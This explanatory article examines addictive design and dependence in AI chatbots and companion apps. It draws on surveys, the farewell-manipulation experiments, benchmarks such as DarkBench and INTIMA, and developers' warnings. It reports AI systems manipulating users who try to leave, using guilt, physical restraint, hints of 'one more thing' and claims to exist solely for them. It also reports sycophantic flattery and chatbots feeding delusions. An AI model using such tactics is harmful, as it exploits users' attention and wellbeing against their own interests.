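# Addictive design and harm in advanced AI products

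## What addictive design and dependence mean for AI products

Addictive design consists of features or trained behaviour that make people use a product more than they would choose on reflection. A company can build such a product unintentionally by keeping whichever changes made people stay. Dependence is reliance that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other parts of their life. Researchers developed most of these ideas by studying drugs, gambling, video games and social media, and have applied them to AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The ideas fit AI imperfectly, and much of the disagreement over "AI addiction" comes from people using the word to mean different things.

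These products run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, draft text and help with work. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a continuing relationship with an AI character. Working agents carry out whole tasks, such as writing and testing software, and may run for hours with little supervision. These categories reflect how the products are marketed more than how people use them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites British research on people who turned to AI for emotional support. Only 5% of them used a chatbot marketed for companionship, while most used general assistants.

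### Four conditions that share a name

Someone "addicted to AI" may be in any of four conditions, and evidence for one of them is poor evidence for the others.

Compulsive use is closest to the everyday meaning of addiction. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks in AI companionship, describes people who report trouble cutting down and who keep returning despite trying to stop or knowing that the habit is hurting them.

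Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort or company in place of people. Definitions vary a lot. The same taxonomy's category of emotional dependence includes users who merely acknowledge that the AI brings relief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase only for intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Two studies that report rates of "emotional dependence" could therefore be counting very different people.

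A user can hand over their judgement to an AI without feeling any affection for it, by letting it decide what they should do, whom to trust, or what their own feelings mean. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower users, distinguishes this from dependence. A person who asks a chatbot for permission before a decision is delegating a judgement, whether or not they would miss the chatbot if it disappeared.

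Newspapers use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions fed by a chatbot. The user comes to believe things the chatbot has made up and gradually withdraws from people who might disagree. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) reports that psychologists are now pressing for safeguards for vulnerable users. The harm lies in the false beliefs, and a person can use an assistant all day without forming any.

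Heavy use is a weak sign of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* tells its classifiers not to count a conversation of a hundred messages as dependence, nor affectionate names for the AI, nor consulting it about every area of life, so long as the user still functions independently and has other resources. Young users described dependence differently in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, for which Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all regular chatbot users, what AI dependence meant to them. Their answers centred on chronic use, efficiency and delegation. Seventy-four respondents agreed that they felt dependent, yet as a group they did not score as dependent on the existing questionnaires. They typically strongly agreed that they used chatbots to make life easier, but mildly disagreed that they used them to manage feelings. The researchers recruited through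 an online panel and an internal newsletter for interns, so the sample cannot give a national rate, but it does suggest that questionnaires adapted from drug addiction miss what many of these users are worried about. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses Reddit posts to divide chatbot addiction into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes".

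### How psychologists recognise a behavioural addiction

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, where no drug is involved. Many researchers start from the "components model", a list of six features that all addictions supposedly share:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, including when they are doing something else.
- Mood change: the person uses it to calm down, cheer up or escape.
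- Tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the effect that a smaller amount used to give.
- Withdrawal: stopping or cutting down brings on unpleasant feelings.
- Conflict: the activity damages relationships, work or study, or sets the person at odds with themselves.
- Relapse: after a spell of control the old pattern returns, sometimes quickly and at full strength.

Some of these features also fit keen hobbyists. A programmer who has just discovered what an AI agent can do may think about it at dinner and want more time with it, which looks like salience and tolerance. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, tested whether the six features belong together. They gave 2,761 pupils in Spain two popular questionnaires on social media use, along with measures of mood, loneliness and self-esteem. Salience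 and tolerance formed a separate group from the other four features. Pupils who scored high on mood change, withdrawal, conflict and relapse tended to be more depressed, anxious and lonely, while higher salience and tolerance scores were associated with less depression and higher self-esteem. The survey cannot show causation, and it studied social media rather than AI. Still, measuring addiction by adding up scores for all six features risks counting enthusiasts as addicted, and that risk is surely no smaller with a tool that people use for work.

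Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals has an entry for AI use or problematic social media use. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 includes gambling disorder alongside the drug addictions, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gambling and gaming. Psychologists disagree about whether AI use should ever be added. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review which found that 12 studies did not establish a distinct behavioural addiction.

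### Wanting and liking

People sometimes complain that an app bores them, then open it again a few minutes later. The theory of addiction that Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* helps explain this by separating "wanting", the drive to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. They argue that the brain chemical dopamine governs wanting.

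Their early evidence came from rats. Researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, and the rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any reward. But when researchers put a sweet solution in the rats' mouths, the animals showed the same facial signs of enjoyment as before. Later evidence came from patients taking Parkinson's drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of these patients may develop strong new urges, which in some cases turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

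According to the theory of addiction built on this, repeated exposure to a drug makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people over-reactive to anything that signals the drug, and the change lasts for months or years. Their wanting grows and keeps flaring up at the sight of a cue, but their liking does not grow with it. Robinson and Berridge argue that liking may fall or stay level, and they reject the claim, common in popular versions of the theory, that it must fade. In a ten-year study of drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder, wanting rose while liking stayed high. So if a user says they still enjoy their companion app, that does not show the habit is harmless.

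It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Robinson and Berridge developed the theory for drugs and later extended it to some people with behavioural addictions, based on brain imaging of binge eaters, compulsive gamblers and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour. They also report that rats are more attracted to a cue followed by a reward half the time than to one always followed by a reward. JCOTS similarly argues that chatbot replies, which vary unpredictably, might work as intermittent rewards. This argument is an analogy, and getting varying answers to a tax question differs from playing a slot machine.

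### What a chatbot does that a feed cannot

A social media feed mostly ranks things that other people have made and shows each user the ones most likely to hold their attention, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one person, in response to what that person has just typed. Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations, adapt their tone to the user, and write in the first person, often with expressions of concern. JCOTS uses the term "emulated empathy" for language that a model generates statistically and that stirs an emotional response in the reader, with no experience behind it. Combined with round-the-clock availability, these features can make a chatbot a real help to someone awake and miserable at three in the morning, but they can also give that person a reason not to call a friend.

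Chatbots create new opportunities for dark patterns, which are interface or conversational tactics that steer users against their own interests. On a website, a dark pattern might be a cancel button in pale grey. JCOTS gives chatbot examples such as a reply to "goodbye" that induces guilt, a teaser at the end of an answer, and a reward for logging in every day. A regulator can take a screenshot of the grey button, but a guilt-inducing farewell is harder to document because the model generates each reply afresh and may produce one in some conversations and not in others. Not every prompt to continue is a dark pattern, since a follow-up question may help a confused user.

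Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users when candour would serve them better. A sycophantic assistant abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or praises a weak essay because the user wrote it. Unlike a dark pattern, sycophancy can arise without anyone designing it as a tactic. It can harm someone who uses the assistant only once, but it also matters for dependence because an agreeable assistant is easy to go back to.

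### How training shapes the replies

Developers make a chatbot in stages, and the later ones matter most here.

1. They run a very large body of text through the model and have it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word), adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the errors. The model can then continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.
2. They train it further on examples of good replies to users' requests.
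3. They show people pairs of replies to the same request and record which reply each person prefers. From these choices they train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people will rate a reply.
4. The chatbot writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Stages three and four make up reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model exists because no company could pay people to judge every practice reply. In its standard form, it gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring reply. With a gap of one point, the prediction is about 73% of the time. Because the scores are based on what raters liked, if raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with them, the model will score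 such answers higher and stage four will train the chatbot to give more of them.

JCOTS says this method "optimizes for engagement", but that conflates approval with continued use. A person who picks the better of two replies is expressing approval at that moment, and the basic procedure doesn't record whether anyone came back the next day. A company may also use records of return visits, either as a further training signal or to choose between two versions of a product, but that has to be established for each company.

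Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or sessions. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people try an app in one week and 300 open it again thirty days later, its thirty-day retention is 30%. Neither number distinguishes users who return because the product works from users who return despite having tried to quit. A better product can also have lower engagement, since an assistant that answers a question in one reply logs fewer messages than one that needs six.

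### Who uses these products, and for what

Companies hold the detailed logs, so public knowledge of chatbot use comes largely from surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half never use a chatbot. Roughly a quarter use one daily, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% almost constantly. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier, though the rise is only approximate because Pew changed the wording of its question. Daily chatbot use varies greatly by age, at 31% for ages 18 to 29, 34% for ages 30 to 49, and 7% for ages 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*.

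People use chatbots mostly for practical purposes. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use them to find information, compared with 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

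Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. JCOTS, citing a 2025 Pew survey, reports that 64% of American teenagers use them and 28% use them more or less daily. In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 57% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

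The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, bears directly on the difference between wanting and liking. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, for about an hour on the days they used it. Only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider than for any other screen medium in the survey. The institute's first explanation is that teenagers treat AI as a tool, and few people love using tools such as search engines. That is probably a better explanation than wanting without liking. Only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, which gives little sign of widespread craving.

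However, averages can hide serious problems among a small group of users. An OpenAI analysis cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the company's own detection method and found signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 150,000 people per 100 million.

Critics of the industry argue that AI products are already designed to keep people using them, because AI companies pursue engagement much as social media companies did. Some developers have publicly warned of this danger but think careful companies should keep building. Other people, including some psychologists, think "addiction" is the wrong diagnosis for most heavy use and that adults should decide for themselves how much to use these products.

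## The view that AI products are already built to hold their users

The critics' case does not depend on anyone in the industry being malicious. It has four steps:

1. Companies earn more when people use their products more, whether the money comes from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising.
2. They therefore measure use, and keep the changes that increase it.
3. People respond to warmth, flattery and guilt, even when they know that a machine is producing them.
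4. A product that a company keeps adjusting to increase use will therefore come to exploit those responses, with or without intent.

Researchers, consumer groups and lawyers all make versions of this argument, but they differ over how much intent they see. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that companies want to maximise their number of users, the time those users spend and the sensitive information they reveal. He attributes most of the resulting manipulation to intentional design. Dongwook Yoon, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, blames "deliberate design decisions by some of the corporations involved" in the university's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*. Meetali Jain, the lawyer who filed the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies, describes chatbots as "social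 media on steroids" in a 2026 piece of that title from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, count a manipulative tactic as a dark pattern whether a developer planned it or it emerged from training.

This view is easier to defend if it doesn't claim that companies intend to manipulate users. Suppose a company tests two farewell messages on 100,000 users each and keeps the one that leads to more conversation. If that message hints at a secret the user will miss by leaving, the company has adopted a manipulative tactic without needing to intend it.

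Some steps in this argument are less certain than they look. More use does not always bring in more money. Each message from a subscriber on a flat monthly fee adds to the company's computing bill, although daily users are also less likely to cancel. Advertising makes the incentive simpler, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that the pressure to maximise engagement grows as advertising enters AI assistants. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) asserts that current platforms reward time spent, message volume and return visits, but outsiders can rarely see which measures led a company to make a particular change.

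There is better evidence that people respond to warmth. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat logs of people who had used chatbots very heavily, some of them exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. But people who are already infatuated will write more anyway, so this correlation cannot show that the romance kept them talking. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly varies what the chatbot says and measures how people respond.

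### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, ran that experiment on the moment when users leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and the share passed half in some of the longest. A goodbye therefore gives an app warning that someone is about to leave, and the most engaged users give that warning most often.

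The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play a user who exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although GPT-4o sent them.

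To test whether the tactics work, the researchers recruited 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table covers both the audit and the experiment.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye (average) | Time spent after the goodbye (average) |
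|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A calm goodbye and good wishes | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hinting at something to miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Complains that the user never gave an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
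| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

All five tested tactics kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The hint of "one more thing" produced about 15 times as many messages, but the base was small, since people who received a polite goodbye sent about a quarter of a message on average. Those who received the hint stayed about 80 seconds longer and typed about 17 words in total. Asking what the one more thing is would also be an ordinary response. The experiment establishes that a single sentence can delay someone who has just decided to leave, but not how much time an app gains by doing this every evening for a year, since people might learn to ignore it or might come to feel more obliged to stay.

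Questionnaires filled in afterwards suggest why people stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger explained much of the extra typing after the other tactics but not extra time, probably because irritated people send a short retort and leave. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. The finding on guilt does not support critics who stress it, though De Freitas and colleagues point out that people don't feel much guilt towards an acquaintance of 15 minutes. A user who has confided in the same character for months may react differently.

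The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. The restraint message drew the most hostility, with a third of people pushing back ("Are you threatening me?"). Some stayed polite even then, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a polite goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both, so it does not depend on an established relationship. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left the expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57. People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which is what critics complain about on a larger scale, although a minute of curiosity is very different from the lasting cravings of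 addiction.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Restraint raised the score from 46 out of 100, the score for a neutral reply, to 74, and emotional neglect raised it to 70. The hint scored 43, no different from the neutral reply. This may be the paper's most important result, because a company that tracked cancellations would learn to drop restraint and emotional neglect but would have no commercial reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest.

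None of this settles whether anyone designed the farewells. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters themselves, so a possessive farewell may come from a character that a user wrote to be possessive. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons. The absence of these tactics on Flourish fits the claim that financial incentives drive them. One app with a different purpose is weak evidence for that claim, though it is good evidence that a companion app can let people leave without such tactics.

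### Deletion warnings, notifications and other features of the interface

Fixed text in a product is better evidence of the company's intent than anything a model generates. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* reproduces the message that Character.AI showed people who tried to delete their accounts, which warned that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and their memories together. Everyone who pressed the delete button saw this message, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it. One Reddit user objected in particular to the "we" and thought that children would change their minds after reading the message.

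Some apps also contact people who have already left. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) reports that Character.AI introduced features that let its characters start a conversation and notify the user by email. Claypool describes notifications to less active users in which the companion claims to be lonely and to miss them. Many apps send repeated reminders, but a language course's reminders do not usually claim that the sender is suffering. Messages that the user has asked for, such as prompts to take medication, are different, so it makes sense to ask whether the person requested a message and can easily turn it off.

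Iyer's article summarises *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, for which Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon examined eight chatbots in 2025, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Replika and Character.AI. They identified four features that might encourage addiction:

- Replies vary unpredictably, which they compare to the uncertain rewards of a slot machine.
- Text appears gradually. Five of the products displayed it word by word, and two used a fade-in effect.
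- Notifications may give users the impression that the chatbot cares about them and wants to talk.
- Replies are empathetic and agreeable, sometimes regardless of whether the user is right.

The list is a set of hypotheses, because inspecting an interface cannot show how people respond to it. Gradual text is the least convincing item, since showing each fragment as the model generates it spares the reader a wait. The case against notifications is based on research showing that they contribute to compulsive phone use on social media, but a message from a character that professes affection could have a stronger or weaker effect than an alert about a photograph. Shen and Yoon propose modest remedies. They say users should be able to switch off notifications easily, and companion apps should teach them that the character is not human.

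### Three kinds of self-described addiction

Shen and Yoon later worked with three other researchers on the "AI Genie" study, which starts from users rather than interfaces. They collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use. They could assign 224 of these to one of three types:

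- In escapist role-play (125 cases), people become absorbed in fictional worlds that they create with the chatbot and come to prefer them to their own lives. Some had long struggled with excessive daydreaming, and the chatbot made the daydreams more vivid.
- In pseudosocial companionship (86 cases), people grow attached to the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness was the most distinctive background factor.
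- In epistemic rabbit holes (13 cases), people compulsively ask one question after another, often while telling themselves that they are being productive.

The researchers trace all three to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want, on nearly any subject, with almost no effort. This complicates the critics' argument, because a good deal of the pull came from the product doing what its user had asked. Among role-players, the design feature that stood out was customisation, with 22 mentions. Among people attached to a companion, 13 mentioned its agreeableness and 11 mentioned emotional manipulation. Giving users what they ask for can still be addictive design, but it is much harder to fix. A company can remove a guilt-inducing farewell without losing anything users value, but making the stories worse would disappoint everyone who enjoys them in moderation.

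Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms, most often salience (109 entries). Among Spanish pupils using social media, salience was one of the features associated with higher self-esteem, so it may reflect enthusiasm as much as illness. Conflict with other parts of life (63 entries) and relapse (45) are more worrying. One user reinstalled the app every time they deleted it and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Users came to open more conversations and bring the chatbot more kinds of problem, but the researchers did not find that they needed ever more hours to get the same effect.

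Users' accounts of recovery also differed by type. Thirteen people found simply trying to quit helpful, and 15 did not. Substitutes such as writing, drawing, gaming or a new hobby did better, especially for role-players, and were described as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who reported trying it and none of the three role-players. These numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that role-players who miss a story would need a different replacement from companion users who miss a friend.

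The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers sought out people who already considered themselves addicted and did not interview or diagnose anyone. It provides a few hundred reasonably detailed accounts of people who wanted to stop and found it hard. Shen told UBC that companies' recent measures to reduce emotional reliance are a step in the right direction but not enough.

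### Whether users notice

If people could spot these tactics, they could avoid the products that use them. Shi and colleagues tested whether they can by interviewing 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with two possible replies, one of which contained a dark pattern. The researchers did not tell participants this, but asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

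Most participants caught the flagrant cases. Of the 34, 31 objected to a chatbot that turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual, and 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations. But only 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation, and only 17 noticed excessive flattery. On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not consistently do better.

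The interviews help explain why participants missed some of the tactics. They expected an assistant to be nice, so they mistook flattery for politeness. When the chatbot in one scenario praised a user for stopping their medication, a participant called the reply "heart-warming". Others recognised a tactic but liked the reply anyway because it was comforting or entertaining.

The sample was small and young, and many of the participants studied computing or design. They also read replies side by side while an interviewer asked about manipulation, which made it much easier to notice. Someone chatting alone would probably notice less. Together with the farewell experiments, this makes it doubtful that consumers will leave a product because of its subtler tactics.

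### How far the social media comparison goes

Jain's phrase "social media on steroids" expresses a common fear that the AI industry is repeating the mistakes of social media. She told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that around 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, including dependency, lost sleep and delusions. About 80% were men, and some had used chatbots for 10 to 16 hours a day at their worst. Because these people chose to contact a lawyer, their reports indicate how severe the harms can be but not how common they are. OpenAI responded that it has kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. Character.AI said that it had taken "decisive steps" on safety for teenagers.

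Like social media companies, AI companies can profit from attention and use notifications to bring people back. Claypool reports that average daily use of Character.AI has been as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. Social media companies removed stopping points by replacing pages with an endless scroll, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* argues that unlimited topics and parallel conversations have a similar effect in chatbots.

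The analogy is weaker because a video feed plays the next clip unless somebody intervenes, while a chatbot normally stops after each reply until the user types something. The chatbot's user therefore makes a small decision to continue at every turn. People may also stay on a feed because leaving would mean losing touch with friends who use it, a reason that doesn't apply to a chatbot.

In other respects a chatbot has more power than a feed. Because it writes for one person, it can produce the exact scene a user has in mind. It can also make leaving feel rude, which a feed doesn't. The farewell experiments worked partly because people applied the manners of human conversation to the chatbot, an effect that social media research barely covers.

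Evidence of harm from other technologies does not automatically apply to chatbots either. Iyer describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 adults by Xing Zhang and colleagues, who found that people who scored high on chatbot dependence also tended to score high on internet and smartphone dependence. Internet and smartphone dependence were strongly associated with depression, but chatbot dependence was only weakly associated with it. Most participants used chatbots for purposes other than entertainment. Minutes of use, the standard measure for social media, may also be a misleading measure of dependence on AI. A person who consults an assistant for thirty seconds before every small decision could be more dependent than one who spends an hour a week writing stories with it.

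The history of social media is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of companies' incentives, but showing that chatbots cause the same damage requires studies of chatbots themselves.

### Whether the case extends to general assistants

The obvious reply to the critics is that their best evidence comes from companion apps, which companies sell as friends and lovers, so clingy behavior would not be surprising. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately chose these apps over general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the 37% figure does not measure how an ordinary assistant responds to "goodbye". The distinction matters because of scale. Claypool cites a projection of a little over $120 million in revenue for companion apps in 2025, a small sum for the technology industry, while ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users that year.

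Critics can point to tests of general-purpose models. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other models judge the replies. On average, 77% of replies to the relevant prompts showed "user retention", which the paper defines as attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Despite the name, the test did not measure whether users stayed. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke this behaviour, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The result that holds up best is the wide gap between models, which suggests that developers can choose how much their models do this.

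In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested four somewhat newer models, including Claude-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 368 prompts based on psychological theory and on what users write. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models. This result is harder to dismiss because the models were built for general use. But it shows how such a model responds once someone has raised an emotional subject, and a distressed person may need a warm reply.

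*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to score real support separately from a show of warmth, in Chinese and English. Under its criteria, a good companion has to know when to challenge the user and when to leave a question open. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive. The most capable general models also fell short, mainly on the substance of their support. A benchmark that simply counts friendly replies would penalise good support along with bad.

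Benchmarks score replies, so they cannot measure what happens to people over weeks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), most of them at the institute Data & Society, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The study was open to users of purpose-built mental health apps, but every participant used a general assistant. Most had started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters without noticing. "I actually don't remember how I got started," one said. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports a similar shift in an OpenAI study. Participants at first preferred people for emotional support, but a month of routine conversation with a general assistant moved their preferences meaningfully towards AI.

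Vecchione and colleagues attribute users' reliance to human-like cues, automatic validation, constant availability and weak mechanisms for helping people disengage. They also argue that safety checks miss reliance that builds up gradually because they focus on crises and single replies. This is a plausible account of how a general assistant could foster dependence, but being always available and doing little to help people stop is quite different from pleading with users who try to leave, as the apps in the farewell study did. Vecchione's participants also had their own reasons to continue. One had given up therapy because of the cost, and others did not want to burden their friends. Their realistic alternative to the chatbot was often no support at all, so their continued use is weak evidence that the design was responsible.

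Claypool offers two examples of companion-like features in general assistants, the second stronger than the first. The first is Google's "Gems", customised versions of Gemini, which by his own account Google promotes as career coaches and coding helpers. The second is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a notably warm and sometimes flirtatious manner. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers. This does not prove that OpenAI set out to create the attachment, but it shows that the mechanism critics describe can work without such a plan, because users' attachment gave the company a commercial reason to bring the model back.

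## The view of developers who warn of addiction and keep building

OpenAI had warned about this kind of attachment a year before GPT-4o's users protested, and its technology chief had raised the danger of addiction a year before that. Executives at Microsoft and Anthropic have since published related warnings. None of them concluded that their company should stop building AI. They roughly hold that AI could harm people in this way, that the harm depends on how developers design their systems, and that careful developers should therefore keep building. Most of their reasons for continuing, however, come from arguments about other dangers, which is the weak point in their view.

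### OpenAI's warnings in 2023 and 2024

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at the Atlantic Festival in September 2023. TheBlaze's *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people*, relying on a report in the Epoch Times, quotes her as warning that, as AI systems grow more capable, developers might design them badly and make them "extremely addictive", and that people might then "sort of become enslaved" to them. She called this a significant risk but did not say which designs she had in mind. She said that developers could not know in advance how people would respond, so they would have to find out.

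In a separate interview quoted in the same article, Murati presented reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of making AI more likely to do the right thing. She treated human approval as a safeguard, but many critics now regard it as one cause of the problem. Murati has since left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab. According to *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026), the company's only product so far is a service for customising open-source models.

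OpenAI's next warning came in the *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, which describes the model and the safety tests OpenAI ran on it. A short passage on emotional reliance reports that during early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that people might come to need less human contact, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships. It also suggested that long use might change how people treat each other, because GPT-4o lets users interrupt it whenever they like, which is rude between people.

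The most important point in the passage is that a model that completes tasks and recalls details about its user creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". The same feature is both useful and risky, so OpenAI could not simply remove it.

OpenAI did follow up, by studying how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that a new voice mode prompted the study, the company's first on the subject. During a live demonstration in May 2024, the voice became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. But the research did not prevent further problems. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.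 According to the journalists, OpenAI had adjusted the product and inadvertently destabilised some of its users.

### Altman on attachment to models

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, Altman wrote a long post on X about people's attachment to particular models, which he said "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing the old models had been a mistake, and said OpenAI had been tracking the attachment for about a year. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces the start of the post.

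Altman worried less about delusions than about subtler cases, because he thought it was fairly clear how a chatbot should respond to a deluded user. PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* quotes his test for the subtler cases. If people get good advice, move towards their own goals and grow more satisfied with their lives over the years, OpenAI will be proud of the product even if they rely on it a lot. If they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term wellbeing, "that's bad". Salon (2025) reports that he was also concerned about users who want to step away from ChatGPT but feel they cannot.

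This standard is sensible and close to asking what people would choose on reflection, but it is hard to apply because a user who is drifting unknowingly can't report it. Altman answered that OpenAI can measure its effects better than earlier technology companies could, partly because ChatGPT can ask people about their goals. That seems optimistic. One Reddit user mourning GPT-4o called it "my partner, my safe place, my soul", and someone in that position would presumably have told the model that it was doing them good.

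OpenAI's measures of success have a similar problem. The Decoder reports that the company wants ChatGPT to be useful rather than to maximise engagement, and that it planned to add break reminders during long sessions. OpenAI says the real test is whether people come back and feel that they are making progress. But users who are stuck also come back, and Altman had just said that feeling better could be misleading.

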